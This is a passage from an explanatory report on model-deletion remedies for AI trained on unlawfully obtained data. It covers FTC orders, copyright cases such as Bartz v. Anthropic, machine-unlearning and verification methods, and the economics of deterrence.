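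The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that deletion orders now serve two different purposes. Her article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which the *UC Irvine Law Review* accepted for publication in 2026, separates orders aimed at unlawfully gathered data from orders aimed at harmful use. She discussed the argument on the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* in August 2026 (Frazier and Lee 2026).

A deletion order can take away what a developer gained from improperly obtained data, on the same principle as making a trustee give up a secret profit. Such an order makes sense even if the model works perfectly and hurts nobody. An order can also protect the public from harmful use, as a product recall does, whether or not the developer obtained the training data lawfully. A regulator that confuses these purposes may order the wrong model deleted. Rite Aid had to delete models derived from its customers'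 pictures, but it had bought its system from outside suppliers, and the software that produced the false matches was not necessarily trained on those pictures, so other shops could go on using it.

Lee objects more broadly that an AI system usually has many makers. For example, one company gathers data, a second trains a general model on them, a third adapts the model for hospitals, and a hospital uses the result. If the first company gathered the data unlawfully and sold them, it has no model to delete. The order would have to go to the second company, which may have believed the seller's assurances, and would also affect the hospital and its patients, who did nothing wrong.

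A wrongdoer that does have a model may lose little by deleting it, because it can train another on lawful data, as Paravision evidently could, or buy one. Its loss is then the cost and delay of replacing the model, which may be much smaller than the profit it has already made. Lee thinks courts and regulators should ask whether a remedy addresses the harm in question and consider its total effect on everyone who depends on the model. She expects that model deletion will often fail this test and wants a wider choice of remedies.

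Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that model deletion is likely to be disproportionate, and contrary to law, in several important kinds of case. His example is the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, in which the newspaper's articles were a small part of the models' training data.

### The case for deletion

The remedy's defenders made most of their arguments before Lee published hers, but those arguments partly answer her. The first is that if a regulator can neither fine a company nor recover its wrongful profits, the model may be the only gain it can take away. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, however serious, and Everalbum paid nothing, as Chopra complained. In April 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the main law the agency used to go to court did not allow it to recover such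 profits.

Deletion can also hurt a company more than a fine. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* reports the view that a company may treat a fine as an ordinary expense, while losing a model interrupts its business. Privacy groups also saw the model itself as something the company had taken from its users. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* describes the deletion of Everalbum's algorithms as just as significant as the new duty to ask for consent. In *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2022) explored how the remedy might work outside consumer protection law.

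Defenders of deletion orders can also answer the objection about innocent customers. A rule that spared any model on which enough people depended would favour companies that sold their models widely before anyone noticed the wrong. A regulator could instead give the company time to train a clean replacement, so that customers could switch before the old model was deleted. An order can also address data held by other companies. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to delete its own copies of images and direct third parties to delete the images and any algorithms they had developed from them. Such a direction from a customer is useful, but weaker than a court order because the third party has not agreed to the settlement.

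Lee's argument seems stronger for harmful use than for unlawful data. The five-year ban protected Rite Aid's shoppers, and deleting the photographs stopped the chain from matching the same people again, while deleting models added little. For unlawful data, the alternative to an imperfect deletion order is often letting the company keep everything, and the order at least makes the company pay for a replacement. But Lee is right that this works only if the company that broke the law also has the model.

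### The retreat in the United States

The FTC has become much less willing to use strong remedies against AI companies since Andrew Ferguson became its chair in January 2025. One sign of this is its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the tool invented details in these reviews. In the settlement, Rytr agreed to stop offering the review feature but did not have to delete anything. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the settlement, in part because the tool also had honest uses.

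In July 2025 the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr is therefore free to offer the feature again. This suggests that a ban in a consent order, even one meant to last 20 years, lasts only as long as the regulator supports it. Deletion is harder to reverse, because a later Commission can let a company train new weights but cannot restore those already destroyed.

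The next test was a case that looked much like Everalbum's. In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, emailed one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid to say he had realised that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million of its users' photographs and information about who they were and where they lived. Clarifai paid nothing, and the two companies signed no agreement limiting what it could do with the data.

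OkCupid promised in its privacy policy not to share personal data in this way without letting users opt out. In 2019, when the *New York Times* was preparing a story about the transfer, OkCupid denied having helped Clarifai. It also told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information was false. The FTC opened an investigation after the story appeared and took almost seven years to bring a case.

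The FTC filed the complaint and a settlement on 30 March 2026. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and a sister company in the Match group from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal data. They must submit a report after a year, keep records, and notify the FTC of certain corporate changes. The ban covers only the OkCupid service and any dating site that succeeds it, not Match's other brands, such as Tinder.

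The FTC's order against OkCupid and Match does not require anyone to delete photographs or models, although some accounts of the case say it does. The companies also do not have to pay anything or tell the people in the photographs what happened to the pictures. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's note on the first privacy case of its kind under FTC Chairman Ferguson, contrasts the settlement with many earlier ones that required notices and continuing privacy programmes.

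Clarifai deleted the data anyway and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not passed the data to others. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything. Trahan called the confirmation "a step in the right direction" but said the agency should never have settled for less. The FTC's spokesman called the issue "completely baseless" and blamed Democrats for inventing it.

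The people in the photographs got roughly what an order like the one against Everalbum would have given them, but nearly twelve years after the transfer, and no order required it. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Its certificate to the FTC reportedly covered the data, while the assurance about the models went to a member of Congress. If a model still existed, the FTC could not punish Clarifai for breaking an order, because there is none, though lying to a federal agency can be a crime.

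The case also illustrates Lee's point about supply chains. OkCupid broke the promise, but Clarifai had the models, so ordering OkCupid to delete every model it had trained on the photographs might have deleted nothing. The FTC could have used the clause from Rite Aid's order to make OkCupid ask Clarifai to delete what it had received. Or it could have tried to bring a case against Clarifai, which had asked for the data, but would have needed to show that Clarifai itself had broken the law.

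On the day the FTC announced the settlement, another commissioner, Mark Meador, told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that he ruled out no option but said a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". They note that the FTC had also left deletion out of a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. Meador's test is close to Lee's, and a careful regulator could use it to write better deletion orders. But the problem in the OkCupid case was that another company had millions of people's photographs, and the order did not address this.

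### Destroying infringing copies

American copyright law allowed courts to order the destruction of infringing material long before the FTC began ordering deletion. Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a judge impound suspect copies while a case is pending. In a final judgment, the judge may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used unlawfully. This power extends to plates, moulds, master tapes and other articles the infringer could use to make more copies.

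Congress wrote the section with printing presses and record factories in mind, and it is easiest to apply to training data. If a developer's copies of a novel infringe copyright, a court can order the files destroyed. To have the model destroyed as well, the novel's author would need to show one of two things.

The model might be an unlawful copy if its weights contain the novel in recoverable form. The Munich court took that view of song lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI in November 2025, and of six songs in *GEMA v. Suno* the following July. Or the model might be an article for making copies, like a printing plate, if users can get it to output long passages. Destroying a plate that can print only one novel deprives its owner of little more than the chance to infringe again, but a large language model that can reproduce some passages can also write computer code or translate a letter.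 Under the section, the court "may" order destruction, so a judge who found that the model infringed could still refuse, and might prefer to require a filter or award money.

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporated its articles. Wilf-Townsend thinks granting this request would be disproportionate. The request may also help the newspaper in negotiations, since even a small risk of losing its main models would be expensive for OpenAI.

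### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest copyright settlement so far did not require Anthropic, the defendant, to delete its models. The writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in August 2024 for copying their books. Anthropic had bought and scanned many printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million digital copies from pirate libraries.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on the authors' books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He also held that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, whatever Anthropic later did with them. That part of the case was heading for trial, with the authors representing a very large group of copyright owners. The law allows damages of up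 to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so Anthropic could have owed a ruinous amount.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies of those files, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, overruling objectors who wanted Anthropic to delete its models too.

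Under the FTC's definition in the Everalbum case, any model that Anthropic had trained even partly on the pirated files would have been "affected work product". The difference lies in which conduct was treated as the wrong. Everalbum's users had grounds to object to the use of their faces to develop face recognition. Alsup had found nothing unlawful in Anthropic's training, only in how the company had acquired and kept some of the books. On that view, a model is not a gain from the wrong, even if the pirated copies made it easier or cheaper to build.

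The objectors had a reasonable complaint. Anthropic can buy and scan lawful copies of most of the books it has to delete, so the destruction clause costs it little compared with the payment. Deleting the books also doesn't change the weights of any model already trained on them. But at trial the plaintiffs might well have failed to win what the objectors wanted, since Alsup had ruled against them on training. A class settlement also has to be fair overall, but it doesn't have to give every member their preferred remedy.

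The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct and does not release claims about what its models output. An author can therefore still sue if she gets Claude to reproduce a chapter of her novel, and she could ask the court to treat the model as a copy or as a means of making copies.

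## How a model is deleted or made to forget data, and how anyone can check

If a court treated a language model as an unlawful copy of a novel, it would still have to decide what the developer must do. The developer could destroy the model, train it again without the novel, retrain only the part that learned from the novel, adjust the existing weights, or leave the weights unchanged and block answers that quote the novel. Each method generally costs less than the one before it and removes less.

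Researchers at Amazon published an early classification of these methods in *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), based on when the developer has to act and how certain the result is. A developer can retrain after someone complains, which guarantees that the data have no influence on the new model. Training in separate parts gives the same guarantee, but only if the developer planned for it. Approximate unlearning can also be done after a complaint, but its result is only probable. The classification does not cover destroying the model outright or filtering its outputs.

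| Method | Cost | What it guarantees | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the model | The model and everything that depends on it | Nobody can run the destroyed copies | Other copies, descendants, the means to rebuild |
| Retrain without the data | About as much as the original training | Those records did not influence the new weights | The same facts, learned from other records |
| Retrain the affected part | A share of the training, and often some accuracy | The same as full retraining | The same as full retraining |
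| Approximate unlearning | Far less than retraining | Usually nothing provable in a large language model | Knowledge that further training can bring back |
| Block outputs | Least | Nothing about the weights | Everything the model learned |

### Destroying the model or training it again

To destroy a model, a developer erases the model's weights from its servers and backups, and deletes the checkpoints, which are copies that training software saves during training. This achieves little if the developer keeps the training data and code, because it can use them to train a very similar replacement.

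To retrain a model from scratch without the disputed records, the developer first has to find them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks a company to remove her pictures from an image generator's training data. The company has to decide whether her request covers family photographs and pictures in which she is in the background, and its search tools will miss some of them anyway.

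Retraining a very large model for every deletion request would be extremely expensive, though a developer could collect requests and retrain once for all of them. Achille and colleagues note that retraining may also break customers' software built around the old model, because two models trained on the same data behave somewhat differently.

Even perfect retraining can expose other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset just by asking for deletions.

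### Retraining only the affected part

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) randomly divided the training data into equal parts, called shards, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' answers by vote. When someone asked for a record to be deleted, only the model trained on that record's shard needed retraining.

Suppose there are S shards and k records to remove. One record misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all k miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵏ. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

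1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

With 20 shards, the developer would have to retrain an average of 5% of them to delete one record, about 40% to delete ten and over 99% to delete a hundred. These shares don't depend on the total number of records, so deleting a hundred records scattered among a billion would still require retraining nearly everything.

Using more shards helps with this. With 1,000 shards, deleting a hundred records would affect fewer than 10% of them, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, such as reading house numbers in photographs, and using more shards lowered it by more than five. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 kinds of picture, 20 shards lowered accuracy by 19.45 points, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among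 the model's five best guesses. Removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining everything. The accuracy loss fell to about two points when the models started from one already trained on other pictures, but this only helps if nobody wants any of those pictures removed. *Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026), a survey, still describes this trade-off as an obstacle for large models.

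Achille and colleagues point out that a developer that groups records by source instead of at random can drop a whole source with almost no computation. Everalbum could have met its deletion order this way if it had kept Ever users' photographs in a separate shard.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model on this principle. They trained a base model on public web text, then a separate module for each additional dataset, such as news or mathematics. A component called a router chooses which modules handle each piece of text. Removing a module removes its dataset from the model without further training. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

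A smaller version with four modules averaged 47.8 across 24 tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A conventional model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used twice as much computing power. With equal computing power and half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3. Keeping the datasets separate therefore lowered scores only modestly. However, the method removes datasets rather than people, so removing one dataset would do little for someone whose name appears in several.

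Developers can also keep an exact log of training. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the examples, the random numbers and other settings during a further round of training on existing models. To delete a record, the software returns to a checkpoint from before the record's first use and repeats everything after it, leaving the record's place blank. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, removing a random 5% of the examples gave exactly the same weights as a separate run that had also skipped them. But if deletion requests are scattered through the training data, the developer must still repeat almost all of the training, and a developer that kept no log cannot create one afterwards. The log could also undermine model deletion, because a developer that keeps it along with the data and checkpoints could rebuild a destroyed model exactly.

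Another approach is differential privacy, in which the developer adds random noise during training so that no small group of records can have more than a slight effect on the model. Achille and colleagues regard it as in many ways the best standard, but in 2023 it was untested on the largest models. Bourtoule and colleagues had already objected that it still allows a person's data to affect the model slightly, while a person who asks for deletion wants the data to have no effect.

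### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning starts from a model that has already been trained. The developer chooses examples to forget and examples to keep, then trains the model a little further. Some methods reverse the usual training adjustments so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Others scramble the model's internal calculations on a subject, or train it to answer "I don't know".

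The usual standard of success is a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained without the data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard definition. Training involves chance, so it compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models,

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in R) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce identical distributions of models, and larger values allow larger differences. Checking this properly would mean retraining many times, which is the expense that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Researchers therefore usually ask the model questions about the forgotten material and count the failures.

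A model can pass such a test and still have the knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless examples that contained none of it. The study attributes this to similar sentence structure in the harmless examples and the forgotten text. This is worrying because developers and their customers routinely fine-tune models and could restore forgotten content by accident.

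Compressing a model can also bring back knowledge it was meant to forget. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper computers. Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly, so rounding can turn the old and new weights into the same numbers. In an example from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), the compressed model recovered about 89% of the forgotten knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a deliberate attack, in which researchers recovered forgotten facts by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations. They derived the pattern from questions in one language, and it also worked in other languages. The researchers concluded that unlearning may suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

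Some recovery of deleted facts is normal. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gave the same extra training to unlearned models and to a model retrained without the facts, and the retrained model also recovered some of them. These were small systems that store facts as links between items, not language models, but the same reasoning applies to language models, which may also work out a missing fact from others they kept. A fair test therefore checks whether an unlearned model recovers more than a retrained one would.

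By that standard, leaving the data out is still clearly better than making a trained model forget it. The new method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than several older methods, but not as well as retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference on a larger scale by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added to a finished model have usually failed within several hundred steps.

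Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran 12 methods on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights and compared the effects on the target material, harmless material from the same field, and general text. Methods that seemed equally effective at making a model forget had often changed the models in very different ways.

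In a test on hazardous biology and computer security, three methods barely changed how one model's weights responded to the target text. Another method did concentrate its effect there, and it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about ten-thousandfold on the hazardous material. But perplexity also rose about a hundredfold on related harmless material, while it stayed the same on general text. A developer who checked only the target and general text would have missed the damage to the model's performance on the related material.

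The models in these tests are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and developers may have better unpublished methods. Based on the public evidence, a company that has used only approximate unlearning can reasonably claim that its model is less likely to output the data, but not that the data's influence is gone.

### Removing data and preventing an output

Bogen and colleagues trace much of the confusion about unlearning to the use of that word for two goals, even though achieving one does not achieve the other. The first is to remove the effect of particular records on a model, and the second is to stop the model from producing particular outputs.

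An output filter does not help someone who objects to the use of her photographs in training. It may even require the company to keep the information it is supposed to hide, because the software needs to have a name on file to block it.

Removing data does not guarantee that a model stops producing something similar. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The training data contained no unlicensed Disney images but included people's own photographs showing Mickey Mouse. When Bogen and colleagues asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a recognisable one. To prevent that by removing data, the developers might have had to take out other cartoon mice too. Similarly, a model that never trained on a woman's records may still infer her illness from what it learned about similar people and from details in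 a user's question.

A court or regulator should therefore decide which goal it is pursuing. The song-lyrics agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic* covers Claude's outputs, so a good filter can satisfy it. The Munich court also forbade Suno to store songs in a model's weights in Germany, which a filter does not prevent. Under the Everalbum order, even flawless unlearning might not be enough, because the company would still have used the photographs to make the model.

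Later work has mostly accepted the distinction and argued about terminology. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that "unlearning" should refer only to removing a defined set of data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They point out that many tests reward a model for failing to answer. A model that refuses every question therefore scores well, even though a retrained model might still answer some questions correctly from other sources.

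Triantafillou and colleagues want to call the removal of specific records "untraining" and to keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, even when the developer may have only a few examples of it. Another paper from the same year makes much the same distinction but uses "unlearning" for the removal of specific records. Triantafillou also worked on the 2024 paper.

A model can retain a concept after one of the records it learned from is deleted. If a developer removes one photograph of a cat, the model will still recognise cats because it was trained on many others. An unusual record has more influence on its own, so deletion tends to benefit people who appear in few records. Removing the only web page about a private person could change what a model outputs about her, while removing one article about a film star would change very little.

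O'Brien and colleagues show that removing data can prevent outputs if the developer removes nearly everything on a subject. Their strictest filter discarded more than 8% of the documents, with no measured loss of other abilities. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt or a search tool found it, as Bogen and colleagues would have predicted.

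### How anyone can check

Regulators have mostly relied on companies' own assurances, such as Everalbum's sworn statements and Clarifai's certificate. A sworn statement takes little effort and makes lying risky for the person who signs it. It works better for file deletion than for unlearning, because an employee can know whether colleagues erased the files, but an honest engineer may wrongly believe that a model has forgotten something. A false statement has no consequences until somebody finds evidence against it.

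Training records could supply some of that evidence, but a developer can forge them. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers reordered the data to fake a record of how a model's weights had changed. A forged log might show how training could plausibly have produced the same weights without the disputed record. Abdullah X accepts that the weights alone cannot prove which records a developer used, and claims only that an auditor can check the procedure. Cryptographic methods can prove that a company ran a particular program, but the company might still have given the program a second copy of the data under another name.

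The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) assumes that a dishonest developer controls the training data, the logs and the final model. Regulators could weaken that control by requiring developers to deposit a digital fingerprint of their data and logs when training ends. A developer could then no longer alter those records unnoticed after a complaint. It could still deposit a fingerprint of false records, but it would have to falsify them before knowing who was going to complain.

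An outside audit could test the model itself. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) proposes a mathematical account of how a regulator might do this. The auditor would decide between two hypotheses, that the developer trained the model without the data or that it trained on everything and then applied unlearning. If the auditor detected a failure, the developer would pay a fine and have to unlearn the data to a minimum standard.

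To test whether a model has forgotten deleted data, an auditor needs a copy of the data, so somebody has to keep one. If she can only ask the model questions, the developer can recognise them and filter the answers without changing the model. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore proposes examining several stages of the model's internal calculations, which are harder to fake than an answer. This requires much more access, and the auditor must also confirm that she has received the model customers use. According to the paper, the field still lacks a check that is both accurate and widely applicable.

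People who suspect that a developer used their data usually cannot access the model's weights. They can try a membership inference test, which looks for signs that the model predicts a text better than it would if it had not trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain why this is poor evidence. Measuring how often the test wrongly indicates that a model trained on a text requires similar models that did not train on it, and outsiders cannot produce them. For example, a model may predict a newspaper article well because it trained on other sites that quoted the article.

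Zhang and colleagues think that canaries (planted text), watermarks in the data, and getting the model to reproduce the data can also provide evidence that a model was trained on particular material. To plant a canary, a writer could generate 1,000 random sentences, choose one at random and hide it on her website. A model that wasn't trained on her site would have only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking that sentence as the most probable. If a model does rank it first, she has good evidence that the developer used her site, and she knows the risk of error. But she has to plant the sentence before the developer collects the data.

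Checking whether a model reproduces data also requires a comparison with a model that never saw that data. In tests of FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues gave models the start of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how often they produced a close match to the rest. The full model did so for 0.7% of the documents, but a model that had never seen the mathematics data did so for 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one obvious continuation.

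All these tests are better at catching a failed deletion than at confirming a successful one. If the hidden sentence still ranks first after a company claims to have removed the site, that is evidence against the claim. If the sentence no longer ranks first, the company may have retrained the model or just suppressed that one sentence.

### Copies and descendants

A developer can delete only the copies it controls. It may have licensed the weights to other companies, and customers may have fine-tuned their own versions. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and keeps most of what the parent learned. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Deleting the parent would therefore leave much of the problem in place if the fine-tuned versions stayed in use. The Everalbum definition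 is broad enough to cover them, but only the company bound by an order has to obey it. A list of everyone who had received the model, like the one the FTC required for Cambridge Analytica's data, would at least show where the copies went.

A model trained on another model's outputs is a harder case. Achille and colleagues suggest that such a model could be acceptable. In their "clean room", a first model learns from the original pictures and generates new ones that are as different from them as possible, and a second model trains only on the new pictures. They argue that the second model should then be free of anything the owners could protect in the originals. But in a flower-recognition test, the second model was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for a model trained on the real photographs.

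Yoon and colleagues are concerned with skills, which a model can keep after losing any trace of the original examples. In their example, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without the right to use them. The model might later fail to reproduce any of the solutions and still be good at mathematics because of them. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, they think proper unlearning should remove it. By the same reasoning, a second model that learned the skill from the first one's answers has also benefited from the solutions.

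Which view is better depends on the purpose of the order. A second model that contains none of people's faces or private details may be harmless if the order is meant to protect them, but if it is meant to take away what a company gained by breaking the law, the clean room lets the company keep part of that gain. Enforcement would also depend almost entirely on records, because tests for the original data may find nothing in the second model.

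None of these methods works on models already released for download. The developer can withdraw its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot erase the files on other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Whoever runs the model can switch off output filters, and anyone with the weights can try to reverse unlearning by fine-tuning. The developer's best opportunity is to filter the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed, but a developer can filter out only what it already knows it should not use.

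## Which remedies change what developers do

Filtering data before training costs money, as does buying lawful data or testing a product before release. A developer that cares only about profit will do these things if skipping them is likely to cost it more. The usual economic condition for deterrence is

p × L > G

A remedy deters a developer who weighs only gains and losses if pL > G, where p is the chance that someone catches the developer and obtains a remedy, L is the loss the remedy causes the developer, and G is the gain from breaking the rule. If p is one in four, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. Many developers also care about the law and about the people they might harm, so some will follow the rules even when they would gain more by breaking them. The model is most useful for comparing remedies.

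### What a deletion order costs the company

After a deletion order, a company can give up the profit its model would still have earned. Or it can train a replacement, and lose only the cost of doing so and the profit it misses in the meantime. It will presumably choose whichever is cheaper, so its loss is

L = min(V, R + D)

V is the profit the model could still earn, R is the cost of replacing it and D is the profit lost through the delay.

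Suppose a company releases a model that will earn $100 million over its life. The model's remaining value halves each year as newer models overtake it, so the company earns $50 million in the first year, $25 million in the second and so on. The company saved $20 million by training on data it had no right to use. Replacing the model with one trained on lawful data would take three months and cost $30 million, $20 million for the data and $10 million for training.

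| When the order arrives | Profit still to come | Cheaper response | Loss | Chance of an order needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | $100 million | Replace the model | $46 million | 44% |
| After 1 year | $50 million | Replace the model | $38 million | 53% |
| After 2 years | $25 million | Give it up | $25 million | 80% |
| After 3 years | $12.5 million | Give it up | $12.5 million | Cannot deter |
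| After 4 years | $6.25 million | Give it up | $6.25 million | Cannot deter |

After four years the company has earned about $94 million from the model, and the order costs it about $6 million. It saved $20 million on data, so it still gains even if it knew from the start that the order would come. In this example, an order can't deter the company if it comes more than about two years and four months after release. A specialised model that kept its value for longer would give the regulator more time.

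Real orders have often come late. The FTC announced its case against Paravision, the company behind the Ever photo app, in January 2021. A Paravision spokesperson told The Register, in a report carried by the AI Incident Database, that the company had released a new face-recognition model in September 2020 that used no Ever users' data, and that the order "mirrors the course we had already set". If the company's account is right, the order required Paravision to destroy models it had already replaced. Clarifai deleted its models nearly twelve years after it received OkCupid's photographs. After twelve years, the model in the example would have about $24,000 left to earn.

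An order that covers a model's descendants can still be expensive when it comes late. Suppose that after three years the company replaces its model with a successor, trained partly on the old model's outputs and also worth $100 million when new. A year later, an order to delete only the old model costs the company nothing. If the order also covers the successor, the company loses $38 million, as it would for any one-year-old model in the example. To include the successor, the regulator would need records of how the company trained it.

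A bar on re-entering the market is harder to escape, because the company cannot get round it by training a new model on lawful data. If a regulator bars the company from selling any model of this kind for two years from the same date, the company loses $37.5 million of the successor's profit, even if the successor never used the unlawful data. The nearest real case is the five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, though Rite Aid used the technology in its shops rather than selling it. Such a bar also keeps a lawful product from customers, so a court would want a good reason for it.

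The chance of an order may matter more than any of these changes. Few developers can think that chance is close to 44%. The FTC took almost seven years to bring the OkCupid case and did not ask for deletion.

### What other remedies cost

| Remedy | Main costs to the developer | What can keep them low |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Reputation; an admission that helps claimants | The company usually chooses the words and the moment |
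| Correction | Staff time | A filter on one name is cheap |
| Disclosure | Reputation, lost users, further lawsuits | Reports to regulators are often confidential |
| Product change | Engineering work; lost users and revenue | The company may set its own standard |

A company that apologises voluntarily presumably expects to gain from it, so the prospect of apologising gives it little reason to be careful beforehand. The main drawback for the company is often the risk that claimants will use the apology in court, and broad apology laws like British Columbia's remove much of that risk. These laws may lead companies to apologise more often, but they also reduce the deterrent effect of each apology.

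Each correction costs a developer little. If handling a complaint and adding a filter takes $500 of staff time, a developer that receives 1,000 valid complaints a year spends $500,000, and it would not spend $10 million on retraining to avoid that. The possible fine of €250,000 per breach in the Munich case gives Google a strong reason to keep its answers about one publisher accurate, but not to check its answers about other publishers. The court's reasoning may have more effect than its order, because if Google is responsible for a false Overview before anyone complains, it can no longer safely wait for complaints.

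Disclosure can hurt a company much more because the company does not control how the recipients respond. Some will stop using the product and others will sue, which makes every other remedy more likely. But a company that never searches its logs avoids these consequences, so a duty to report deters carelessness only if someone else can discover what the company failed to report.

A product change does not become less costly to the developer as a model ages if the order also covers later models, as Anthropic's agreement on song lyrics does. Meta's housing advertisements reached fewer people for the same money, and Character.AI gave up its main product for users under 18. However, the company keeps all the profit it made before the change, so a developer might reasonably release a risky feature, earn what it can and redesign it when a regulator objects. A developer that changes its product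 may also lose users to rivals that kept the feature, which gives it a reason to resist any change that does not bind them too.

### The dispute over deleting models

If a company has already trained and sold a model, it loses almost nothing when ordered to delete only the training files. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a rule rewards the violation. If the expected penalty is less than the price of a licence, taking the data becomes the rational choice. The paper compares the rule to one under which anyone caught with something that isn't theirs only has to give it back.

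One legal argument is that the wrong is complete when the developer copies the work. Unlearning or an output filter may reduce later harm, but cannot undo the copying, just as returning stolen goods does not undo the theft. On this view, the developer would still be liable even if unlearning worked perfectly and the model's outputs matched those of a model retrained without the data.

Utsunomiya and colleagues measure the developer's gain mainly by what it avoided paying for data ($20 million in the example), and add the time it saved. American courts sometimes stop a company that misused trade secrets from profiting from its "head start", and they want the same principle to apply to AI. Deleting the files does not remove the head start, because the model has already been trained on them.

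The economic part of this argument is convincing, because a penalty that costs less than compliance will not deter a company that thinks only of profit. But it doesn't follow that the penalty has to be the loss of the model. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic kept its models and destroyed only the pirated files, but it also paid about $3,000 a book. Judge Alsup had held that it could lawfully buy books and scan them, which would usually have cost far less. The payment therefore removed the gain from piracy, at least for the books the settlement covered.

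The head-start argument also supports a remedy other than model deletion, which its proponents emphasise. Courts in trade-secret cases generally try to make an order last as long as the head start gained. That would suggest keeping the company out of the market for as long as the unlawful data had shortened its development. Deleting an old model would leave the company with the customers it had won early.

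Utsunomiya and colleagues also assume that training on copyrighted work without permission is unlawful. Judge Alsup held the opposite in *Bartz*. Their argument is stronger in a case like Everalbum's, where the use of the data was part of the alleged wrong.

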